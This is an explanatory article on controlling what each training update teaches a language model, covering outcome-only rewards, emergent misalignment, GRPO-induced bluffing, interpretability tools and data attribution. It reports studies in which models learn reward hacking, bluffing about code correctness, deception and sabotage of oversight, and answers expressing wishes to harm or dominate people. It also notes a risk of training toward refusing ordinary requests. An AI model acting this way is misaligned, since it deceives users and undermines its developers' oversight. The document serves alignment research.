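# Aligning a model's training process by controlling what each update teaches

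## What outcome-only training leaves undetermined

Aligning a model's training process means controlling what each training step teaches, so that the model learns only what its developer intends. The idea is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue their developers' aims. It applies mostly to post-training, when a developer turns a language model that can already predict text into an assistant or an agent. Developers usually steer this stage by scoring what the model produces, and they accept whatever internal change raises the score. They could instead examine what an example or a training step would teach, decide whether to keep that lesson, and change the step to match. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, named this "intentional design" in a February 2026 essay, and several research groups have built methods that do parts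 of it.

The case for controlling what each update teaches is that ordinary training scores only the model's output. This outcome-only signal measures how well the model did but not why it produced that output. Different internal changes can therefore earn the same score and lead to different behaviour later.

### What an update scores

A language model computes its output from billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training changes them in small steps. For each update, the training program runs the model on a batch of data and computes a loss, a number that falls as the output gets closer to the target. It then works out the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

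new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. The model uses the same parameters for every input, so an update computed from one example also changes what it does on others. To first order, the change on another input is proportional to the inner product of the loss gradient on the training example and the gradient of the model's output on that other input. Generalisation, meaning what training makes a model do on inputs outside its training data, builds up from many such side effects.

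In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies a response for each prompt. The loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities the model assigns to the response's tokens (words or pieces of words). Training lowers this loss by making the supplied response more probable.

Preference training uses comparisons instead. In direct preference optimisation (DPO) the developer supplies two responses to a prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and the loss is

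−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻) ] )

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before, β a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The bracket measures how much the model has shifted toward the preferred response relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answers in a dataset are both more accurate and longer, then learning accuracy and learning length both lower this loss.

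In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses and a grader gives each one a number, the reward. The grader may be a program that checks the answer (RL with verifiable rewards), a second model that predicts human ratings, or a monitor that flags unwanted behaviour. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. It then makes the above-average responses more probable and the below-average ones less probable. If the grader checks only the answer, GRPO reinforces a correct guess as strongly as a correct answer that the model worked out.

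### Looking inside: features, autoencoders and probes

Researchers can also measure what happens between input and output. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A feature is a pattern in those activations, often a direction, that tracks a concept.

A model that tells a user their poem is wonderful may have judged the poem good, or it may flatter everyone. To tell these apart, a researcher could collect a thousand replies, label each as flattery or honest praise, and fit a small classifier, called a probe, to the model's activations. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a cutoff.

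A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each list of activations from a large stock of features while using only a few at a time. A researcher then reads the texts on which a given feature is most active and may find that they are all flattering. An SAE can therefore reveal a concept that nobody thought to label, although someone has to work out afterwards what each feature tracks. Neither tool shows by itself that the model uses the concept. To test that, researchers steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, and checking whether behaviour changes.

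### One score, several reasons

When the prompts in RL on maths problems include the answer as a hint, copying the hint earns the same reward as solving the problem. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on prompts with such hints and another on clean prompts. With the hint present, the first model's training reward matched or exceeded the second's. But the first model had learned to copy, and it failed when the hint was missing or wrong.

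Models trained on identical data can also generalize differently when nobody has planted a flaw like the hint. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the final classifier and the order of the data. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the task's own test questions, according to *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization* (2023). McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on pairs in which the subject and object trade places. For example, "the judge thanked the pilot" does not imply "the pilot thanked the judge". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the models used syntax and others used a rule close to counting shared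 words, as *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes. The two strategies did almost equally well on ordinary test questions.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified case of how a model ends up with one strategy when the score does not decide between them. It treats the model as a mixture of fixed policies, or ways of responding to prompts. Policy i has weight wᵢ and earns average reward rᵢ on the training tasks. Training can change only the weights, which a softmax computes from adjustable numbers zᵢ. Gradient ascent on the overall average reward R changes each zᵢ at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − R). Every policy that earns less than the top reward r* then fades to zero weight. Between two policies that both earn r*, the logarithm of wᵢ/wⱼ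 changes at the rate (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − R), so whichever starts with more weight pulls further ahead. In these equations, a policy's behaviour outside the training tasks has no effect on how its weight changes.

Barzdukas and colleagues then built a model that roughly fits the description. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 1,500 transcripts of multiple-choice questions. In half of them, a character called Alice answered correctly when the prompt carried the label A and refused when it carried the label B. In the rest, a character called Bob did the reverse. They then trained the model with RL on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A but fell from 0.40 to zero under label B on the same questions. RL had selected the Alice character, including her refusals under label B. Because the experimenters planted both characters,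 the result shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often it would arise without planted characters.

Anthropic has deliberately varied the earlier training that produces a model's starting weights. Its researchers put two copies of a model through an extra training stage, each with a different specification. One specification attributed a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to pro-American values. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on chats that expressed those preferences, and each generalised to the value in its own specification. How far this carries over to full-scale training is unclear. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results for a related technique, training on documents about misaligned AI. This training had effects on closely similar tests, but the effects tended to disappear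 after reasoning post-training.

Training can teach a model the wrong lesson even when every outcome is graded correctly. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment in which a model wrote solutions under a prompt that encouraged cheating. The experimenters discarded every solution that cheated and trained the model on the rest without that prompt. The remaining solutions were all honest, but the reasoning written with them dwelt on cheating more than usual, and the model became more prone to reward hacking (earning high reward in a way the developer did not intend).

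### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a well-known case of training that taught a model far more than its data contained. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response containing a security hole. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of the answers expressed a wish to harm or dominate people. A copy fine-tuned the same way on secure code gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. The loss measured only how well the model reproduced the insecure code, so a model that wrote insecure code but was otherwise unchanged would also have achieved a low loss.

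The size of the effect depends a good deal on the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of about 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions picked for their interesting results, while 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. In their replication on GPT-4o, 7.5% of answers to the eight questions were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. Of the 12 open models they also trained, only two, both above 200 billion parameters, became misaligned under both random seeds tried, and three more did so under one seed. When asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed, the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but wrote of confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

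*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that insecure code is one of many triggers for emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects caused it, and subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. RL on o3-mini, a reasoning model, also caused it when the grader rewarded inaccurate answers. Reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. An RL reward is a single number, which cannot specify a malicious character in any detail, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training draws on a representation the model already has.

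To look for one, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They measured how much more active each feature became on the test questions after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 features with the largest increases, and steered the model with each. Ten stood out. Adding the direction of the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering single features produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 62%, and steering the other way brought misaligned models back close to normal.

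Nobody has settled why narrow data has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the rival explanations are hard to test against each other because they rest on different data and models. It also notes that the type of misalignment varies, with insecure code tending to produce control-seeking and incorrect advice tending to produce harmful recommendations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers mixed ordinary chat into the training data and found significant misalignment in one of six small models. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial properties of the dataset. When they controlled for response length, the rapid recovery that others had seen after a little benign training largely vanished. This is a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' report that 200 benign examples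 realigned their model.

Two further results bear on whether the loss leaves alignment undetermined. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the models learned the coding skill before they became misaligned. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment yet. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping before the misalignment was significant kept at least 90% of the skill. This is a weak guarantee, though, because the significance test can miss a small effect. Early stopping also failed for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of the task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for runs that fitted the data at least as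 well and stayed better aligned. They found no strong examples. It may be that a harmless solution exists in theory but ordinary training on such data rarely reaches it. If so, a developer who wants that solution would have to change the updates.

### When a verifiable reward teaches a model to bluff

In emergent misalignment, the developer's data was bad to begin with. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) instead studies a reward that looks reasonable but can't verify one of the answers it rewards. A model must judge whether a Python function works. It can answer that the function is buggy and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. Or it can answer that the function is correct, which no set of tests can prove. The model receives r for a valid counterexample and b for answering "correct", so it can bluff by calling a buggy function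 correct and always receive b.

Suppose the model's counterexamples succeed at rate p and each success earns reward r. An honest attempt then earns pr on average, while a bluff earns b. If k of the n responses in a GRPO group are bluffs, each bluff's expected reward exceeds the group average by (b − pr)(n − k)/n. The sign of this difference depends only on b − pr, which suggests that training favours honest attempts when pr is greater than b. A developer can check this before training starts. If p is 0.7 and r is 1, training favours bluffing when b is above 0.7.

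Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven conditions. Besides code, they used logic puzzles in Datalog, where the model says whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, and school maths problems where the safe answer is "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if, at the end of it, the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant test items, and as surviving if it did so on at least 60%.

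| Task and starting model | Success rate p | All runs collapsed at pr/b of | All runs survived at pr/b of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after training on certified answers only | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after training on certified answers only | 0.77 | no collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
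| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School maths with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run that started with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Some that started slightly below 1 also survived, because the model's attempts succeed more often with practice, which raises p. If pr/b passes 1 before bluffs displace the attempts, honesty recovers. To confirm this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the model's initial success rate. The average reward was the same at the start, but improving no longer increased it. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with the checker survived and none of those with the lottery did.

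In the study, training on one kind of example also affected the model's behaviour on another. Training on correct programs pushes the model toward the verdict "correct", which is the bluff on buggy programs. An update therefore moves the model toward honesty roughly when pr/b > 1 + κ, where κ measures that push and shrinks as the model's verdicts on correct programs settle. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed correct programs from one run, the model recognised 92% of buggy programs by step 10, compared with 26% when they were included, but by step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy. Raising the honest payoff too far had a similar effect. At pr/b = 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs.

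The collapsed models still represented the difference between the two kinds of logic puzzle internally, even though their outputs had become false. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before RL and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one puzzle of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. But its scores had drifted, so its original cutoff misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles on which the models bluffed.

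All these models had under four billion parameters, and many of the thresholds come from a single run. The case also differs from that of the BERT models, where two strategies scored equally well. Here, the reward is higher for bluffing when the model is below the threshold. Both failures occur because training scores a verdict without access to the reasons behind it.

### What outcome signals do well

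Once someone has written a checker, grading another attempt only takes running a program again. The developer does not have to know how to solve the problem, so the model can find solutions that no one demonstrated. The signal is also tied to real success, unlike a probe's, since a probe can read a concept correctly from a model that fails at its task. In the bluffing study, the share of the models' attempts that succeeded rose by 12 percentage points after training under the checker at pr/b = 0.95. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute about 11 of those points to improvement and the remaining one to the models no longer attempting puzzles they could not do.

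Better outcome signals also fix some of the failures. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only answers with a valid certificate, which the logic puzzles allow for both verdicts, the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest. More varied training data helps because strategies that used to earn the same score now earn different ones. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. The agent learned to run to the end and ignored the coin when they moved it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which scattering the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent collect it anywhere. Variety can help even when the strategies still score the same. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*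 (2026), models with a small vocabulary learned word associations that failed when the experimenters reversed them, while models with a larger vocabulary learned the underlying rule from data that fitted both the rule and the associations.

Moving the coin works because the designer already suspects that its position matters. Betley and colleagues' training data contained no questions about power or harm, and a developer would have thought to add some only after suspecting that those subjects were linked to insecure code.

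## What it means to align the training process

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes that developers who cannot predict what a dataset will teach a model could examine what the model is learning during training. Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, wrote the essay, which the company published on 5 February 2026. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells interpretability (the study of models' internal workings) to other businesses, and it announced a $150 million fundraise at about the same time.

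Developers usually train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the reward, and train again. They find out what the model learned only after the run ends, and only for the behaviours their evaluations cover. McGrath compares this to open-loop control, in which a system follows a fixed plan without measuring the result, like a heater on a timer. He wants training to work more like a thermostat, which measures the temperature and adjusts the heat.

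Aligning the training process requires both a way to observe what an update is about to teach and a way to alter it, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview. The interview's example of control without observation is inoculation prompting, in which the developer asks for an unwanted trait in the training prompt and removes that prompt at test time. The developer attaches the same prompt to every example, including those unrelated to the trait.

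McGrath expects closing the loop to align the training process and to let models learn from feedback in ordinary language. An explanation of what was wrong with a response conveys far more than a score, but ordinary training discards most of that information. If researchers can label parts of a model in plain words, they can match a complaint to the parts responsible.

At present, developers either accept any internal procedure that gives the right outputs or write the program themselves. He wants to give them options in between, which would not require writing a network's internal rules by hand. He thinks most of the early benefit will come in post-training, because by then the model has already formed most of its concepts.

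### One example through four operations

The proposal has four operations: read what an example would teach, decide which lessons to keep, change the update to match, and check the result. McGrath illustrates it with a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Such a text might read, "Arr, 17 doubloons and 25 more be 42, matey." Fine-tuning on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time.

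Goodfire computed the example's gradient and measured how strongly it acted on each feature of a sparse autoencoder. This produced a list of labelled features that the update would strengthen, including arithmetic, pirate speech, encouraging language, and transitional phrases that begin with "So". Someone collecting arithmetic examples probably would not intend to teach the last two.

Someone then has to decide what to do with each item. A user who writes "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate" has settled what to do with the pirate features but not the encouraging language. Besides keeping or discarding a lesson, the developer could amplify the arithmetic, or reverse the pirate lesson so that pirate texts teach the model to avoid pirate speech. No person could sort such lists for every example in a large dataset. In the version McGrath proposes for alignment, a language model sorts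 them, guided by a constitution, a written statement of how the trained model should behave. It examines what each input would teach and selects what the trained model should generalise from it.

McGrath reports that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient, the obvious way to change the update, works very poorly. The training text is still full of pirate words, so the loss still falls whenever the model makes them more likely. Pirate speech also depends on components all over the network, and if the developer blocks one, training strengthens another. McGrath calls this "fighting backprop", short for backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient.

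A lasting change has to remove the incentive. For instance, if the training prompt already asks for pirate speech, the model can predict the pirate words without changing its default style, and more of the remaining loss comes from the arithmetic. McGrath writes that algorithms for selecting lessons exist, but he doesn't say which one he would use on this example or how well it works.

To check the result, the developer could set new problems in plain English and count the correct answers and the pirate words. They could also test for damage, for example by asking the model to talk like a pirate and seeing whether it still can. In a closed loop, the developer uses these results to make the next decisions while the run continues. The check should not rely on the same reading of features that guided the change, because the developer never gets to decide on a lesson that the reading missed.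 Behavioural tests and interpretability tools kept out of training can catch such a lesson.

McGrath concedes that this particular problem has easier fixes. A developer could pair each pirate solution with a plain one and train the model to prefer the plain one. He thinks the advantage of intentional design is that it works on each example as it comes, during the training run, and needs no additional data.

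### How the idea differs from grading answers, steps or principles

Other training methods also try to control more than whether an answer is right. The table compares how they would treat the pirate's correct solution.

| Approach | What the grader judges | What happens to the pirate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | The final answer | Training reinforces it along with the arithmetic |
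| Process supervision | Each written reasoning step | Training reinforces it, unless the grading criteria cover style |
| Constitutional AI | Whole responses, against written principles | Training discourages it if a principle favours plain speech |
| Intentional design | What the update would teach | The chooser sees it as a separate lesson and can leave it out |

Process supervision began with maths. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared it with outcome supervision on school maths problems. Both led to similar final-answer accuracy, but models trained only on answers more often reached correct answers through faulty steps. The next year, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. This model picked out correct solutions to competition problems more reliably than a reward model trained on final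 answers.

Developers now also use language models to score responses against rubrics, which are lists of desired properties. But *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) points out that someone has to think of a property before it can go on the list. A monitor can also lower the reward for misconduct, but *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) warns that this can reinforce misconduct the monitor misses. In all these versions, the grader reads text that the model wrote. Even a grader that gives pirate speech a lower score affects the model only through the reward, which does not determine how the model changes internally.

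Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses written principles to produce the training signal. A model criticises and rewrites its own responses according to the principles, and the developer fine-tunes it on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of responses under the same principles, and its choices supply the reward for RL. Principles can also be turned into training text. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) trained small add-on modules to predict a corpus based on a constitution, and trained others on a control corpus in a similar style. In both cases the principles determine the text or the reward, and gradient descent then makes whatever internal changes fit that text or reward. McGrath's constitution would instead guide backpropagation, so the chooser could keep one lesson from a text and reject another.

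In practice, the boundary with ordinary supervision is less sharp. Bhalla and colleagues treat filtering data, changing the training prompt, steering activations and adjusting the reward as versions of one operation, which they call "explaining away". Each accounts for an unwanted concept by other means, so training does not push the model to learn it. On this view, a developer can control what an update teaches by changing its inputs or its reward, without editing the gradient. Unlike in ordinary supervision, the developer first works out what the data would teach and then chooses the change accordingly.

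### What researchers have built so far

No one appears to have published the full version, in which a language model with a constitution examines every update and chooses what that update may teach. Several groups have built parts of it.

Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire have probably come closest. They use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that separate the preferred responses in a dataset from the rejected ones. A human user marks the concepts the model should not learn, and the researchers adjust training to explain them away. Their system covers all four operations, but the user chooses only once for the whole dataset, before training starts, so it lacks the automated chooser and continuous feedback of McGrath's proposal.

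*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes a way to automate the decision. A frozen copy of the model splits a user's feedback into separate points and sorts them by whether they call for a change in the model's default behaviour, apply only under certain conditions, or give the model nothing to imitate. In the complaint about pirate speech, for example, the user may want plain speech from now on or only in this conversation. But the frozen model works from the text of the exchange, which shows what the user asked for but not what else the update would teach.

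Ward and colleagues automate the choice for each attempt at a task. A monitor flags attempts that contain unwanted behaviour, and the training program confines what the model learns from them to a separate set of parameters, which the researchers later remove. The monitors in their RL experiments were simple rules with deliberate blind spots, and the researchers did not test language models as monitors. The monitors also checked the model's output rather than what the update would teach the model.

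Language models have also begun to supervise training while it runs, though not at the level of single lessons. Rao and Advani (2026), in *AI Training Manager*, sent GPT-5.4 regular measurements from a training run and let it adjust settings such as the learning rate. A separate program blocked any change outside preset limits, and GPT-5.4 could not change the model's parameters directly. In one experiment, a small language model trained for 10,000 steps on only 2,000 short stories, a setup designed to make it memorise them. The final loss on unseen stories averaged 0.900 over three runs when GPT-5.4 managed the settings, compared with 1.971 without it.

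They then trained a simulated robot to reach for targets, with settings that were either too cautious or too aggressive. Safe success rose from 0.413 to 0.705 in the cautious case and from 0.121 to 0.764 in the aggressive one. In each experiment, the comparison runs kept their bad settings to the end. The results therefore show that feedback can rescue a failing run, but not that a language model does better than a standard remedy such as stopping early.

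*Interactive Training 2* (2026) describes a similar agent, built on GPT-5.5, that plans a run, adjusts it as it proceeds and writes down a lesson for the next attempt. Each round starts with a fresh model, so the agent still relies partly on the old cycle of training, evaluating and trying again.

Most of the settings these systems adjust affect everything a model is learning. A lower learning rate, for example, slows the learning of both arithmetic and pirate speech. Choosing between lessons would also take many more decisions. In Rao and Advani's story experiment, GPT-5.4 had about 20 opportunities to step in while the smaller model processed 320,000 passages, counting repeats. Judging each passage would have required about 16,000 times as many decisions. Goodfire's essay says that any tool used during training has to use little compute.

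### From controlled steps to an aligned model

The argument for controlling each step resembles a proof by induction. Suppose the developer accepts all the traits of the starting model, and each update teaches only what the developer intends. Then the final model has only traits the developer accepted or intended. If this worked, it would provide some assurance about situations nobody tested, which evaluations alone cannot provide.

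The model's starting point matters. Bhalla and colleagues found that their model was highly sycophantic before preference training, and that this training changed its general sycophancy only slightly. Even perfect control of the later updates would have kept out new unwanted lessons but not removed the existing sycophancy.

A weaker claim requires much less from the tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues for watching for early signs of bad behaviour during training and intervening before it develops. A simple probe might be enough, because it only has to give a warning in time. McGrath also allows for incomplete control, and says that current tools can already detect and shape broad traits such as verbosity or caution. A developer could benefit from removing some unwanted lessons even if they couldn't claim that the final model is safe.

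The stronger argument holds only if the reading is complete, the choice is right, the change lasts through further training, and the tools stay valid as the model changes.

A complete reading of an update would reveal everything it teaches, including lessons that seem unrelated to the data. Emergent misalignment shows how hard this is. Wang and colleagues could look for their "toxic persona" feature after fine-tuning, but to prevent the problem, a developer would have had to notice the feature before the update, on a list that might consist mostly of programming concepts.

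Existing tools can also break a concept into pieces. Models often represent the days of the week in a circle, but a sparse autoencoder may assign a separate feature to each day. A developer who wants to change how the model handles weekdays could then correct the feature for Monday but miss the one for Tuesday. RL adds another difficulty because the model generates its own training data and a single attempt at a task can be very long.

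Even with a complete reading of what an update teaches, the choice of lessons can be wrong. Bhalla and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants a model to defer less to users' false claims while staying polite and agreeing when the user is right. A single feature labelled "agreement" would not separate these behaviours. Handing the decision to a language model makes it practical but introduces that model's own errors. If the chooser mistakes flattery for kindness, it will probably do so thousands of times, and the errors will add up. The chooser also has to consider how lessons combine. A little more caution may be reasonable in each update, but many such updates may produce a model that refuses ordinary requests.

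The change then has to survive the rest of training. If the data still rewards pirate speech, the next example pushes the model back toward it. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, made this point on Cognitive Revolution, arguing that a correction lasts only if it changes what the loss favours. Goodfire says some of its methods have held up over long runs. The company or its customers may later retrain the model without the same controls, and the argument does not cover those updates.

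Finally, the tools have to keep working while the model changes. Researchers fit a probe or a sparse autoencoder to a model at one point in training, and later updates can change what the features mean. In Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing experiments, the probe's original cutoff stopped working after RL, so a chooser that relied on that cutoff would have approved the wrong updates. McGrath suggests that keeping tools accurate as a model learns may be the hardest interpretability problem for intentional design.

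## Reading what training data would teach

A developer can reject a lesson only after finding it, so the rest of intentional design depends on reading what the training data would teach. Some methods measure how an example's gradient acts on a model's features, others compare the activations of two responses, and others estimate how the trained model would differ without the example. Methods that trace more of the steps between a training text and later behaviour take more compute, and some of them work only after a training run has finished.

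### Gradient attribution

Goodfire produced its list of lessons for the pirate arithmetic text with a calculation called gradient attribution. For every token, backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream, the running list of activations to which each layer of the model adds. Reversing the sign gives the descent direction, the change in those activations that would lower the loss fastest. Goodfire took the inner product of each SAE feature's vector with the gradient, weighted it by the feature's activation, and averaged over the tokens. Using the descent direction, so that a positive score means the update favours the feature, the calculation is

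score = (1/T) Σₜ aₜ (gₜ · d)

where T is the number of tokens, gₜ the descent direction at token t, d the feature's vector and aₜ its activation there.

In a toy example, the text has two tokens and the model has only two activations. The arithmetic feature has the vector (1, 0) and the pirate feature has (0, 1).

| | First token | Second token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent direction | (0.4, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.6) | |
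| Arithmetic: activation × inner product | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Pirate: activation × inner product | 0 × 0.1 = 0 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 |

By this measure, the text teaches pirate speech more than twice as strongly as arithmetic.

At the first token, the descent direction points slightly toward pirate speech, but the pirate feature is inactive, so the token adds nothing to that feature's score. The list could therefore omit a feature that the update would switch on for the first time.

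The calculation also treats activations as if training could change them directly. Training changes parameters, which affect the activations on every text, and the score does not show how far the pirate lesson would carry over to a question about tax returns. In Goodfire's essay, McGrath calls the method "somewhat hacky" and uses the pirate list as an illustration, not a tested forecast.

### Comparing preferred and rejected responses

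Nobody could read such a list for each of several hundred thousand examples. Bhalla and colleagues analyze a whole preference dataset at once, without using gradients. They look for concepts that are consistently more active in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, which DPO may teach the model.

The researchers run an SAE over every prompt and response. A large SAE often splits one behaviour into many narrow features, so they group features that tend to vary together and treat each group as a concept. They then search the data in two ways.

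The feature-conditioned view starts from a concept in the responses and looks for the parts of the dataset where the labels favour or penalise it. To divide the dataset into parts, the researchers group pairs whose responses cover similar concepts, counting both responses together. Because this grouping ignores which response won, it does not decide in advance what the test will find. Within each pair, a feature scores +1 if it passes an activity threshold only in the preferred response, −1 if it does so only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the concept's features gives a number u for the pair, and the researchers compute

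Δ = (mean of u inside the group) − (mean of u outside it)

Suppose the pairs in one group all involve requests for dangerous information. If a refusal feature appears only in the preferred response in 10% of these pairs and only in the rejected response in 40%, the mean of u is −0.3. If the mean outside the group is +0.05, Δ is −0.35, and DPO will probably teach the model to refuse such requests less often. Subtracting the mean outside the group matters because preferred responses may be longer and so activate more features of every kind.

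To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, the researchers compute Welch's statistic,

t = Δ / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁² and s₂² are the variances of u inside and outside the group, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs. They also split the data in half and keep a finding only if Δ has the same sign in both halves. This second check is lenient, since a difference that is pure noise would pass it about half the time.

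In the prompt-conditioned view, the researchers pick out the prompts that most strongly express some concept and check whether the gap between preferred and rejected responses differs from the gap in the rest of the data. This helps when the same change would be good in one context and bad in another. For example, a dataset that rewards refusals might teach the model to turn down unsafe requests, or it might teach it to turn down ordinary requests for advice.

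In both views, GPT-5-mini writes a description of each group from a sample of its examples, and a person browses the results in a viewer that shows the examples themselves.

### What the pipeline found in Dolci

Bhalla and colleagues tested their predictions on Dolci, an open dataset built for the Olmo family of language models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's demonstrations, predicted from its preference pairs how DPO would change the model, and then ran DPO. They compared responses sampled before and after DPO to measure how much each concept's activity had changed.

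The feature-conditioned predictions matched the observed changes closely, with an R² of 0.9, meaning that a straight line through the predictions accounts for 90% of the variation in those changes. The prompt-conditioned predictions reached 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues expected them to do worse because many prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

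The test that produced the high R² of 0.9 was fairly easy. The prompts came from Dolci, so the result shows that the model picked up the dataset's preferences on similar prompts, whereas emergent misalignment appeared on questions unrelated to the training data. The researchers also used the same SAE to make the predictions and to measure the outcome, so any concept for which the SAE has no feature would be missing from both.

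Behavioural tests that don't depend on the SAE partly make up for this. The feature-conditioned view showed many pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request. On standard safety benchmarks, the model did comply with harmful requests more often after DPO than before. The same happened in three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so DPO may have taught them to refuse less in general.

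The prompt-conditioned view found rarer problems:

- When a user proposed a speculative physics theory, the preferred responses tended to flatter the user and accept the theory's framing.
- Some pairs rewarded fan fiction on questionable themes.
- Others taught the model to recognise which benchmark a question came from, which would make its later scores on that benchmark hard to trust.
- On sensitive topics, the preferred responses contained more links. When the researchers inspected the links that the trained model produced, almost all turned out to be invented.

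All four behaviours became more common after DPO, but they were among the pipeline's most striking findings, and Bhalla and colleagues do not give a success rate for everything it flagged. The fan fiction also had an earlier source. When the researchers adapted the pipeline to data without pairs, they found a much larger group of similar examples in the demonstrations the model had already trained on. A developer who read only the preference data would have missed most of these examples.

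Predicting a change correctly does not prove which examples caused it. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) tested causes directly by retraining a model on altered data. They studied Olmo 2 7B, an earlier model from the same family. Before DPO, the model almost never complied with harmful requests that ended with a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. After DPO, it complied with them about 7% of the time.

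To find the training pairs responsible for a change in the model's behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri collected prompts that showed the change. They ran the old and new responses through the pre-DPO model and took the difference between their average activations as the direction of the change. They then computed the same difference for the accepted and rejected responses in each of the 378,341 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences aligned with the direction of the change.

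Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%, while swapping their labels instead cut it by 78%. The ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model judge the pairs, and it identified the responsible pairs better than either.

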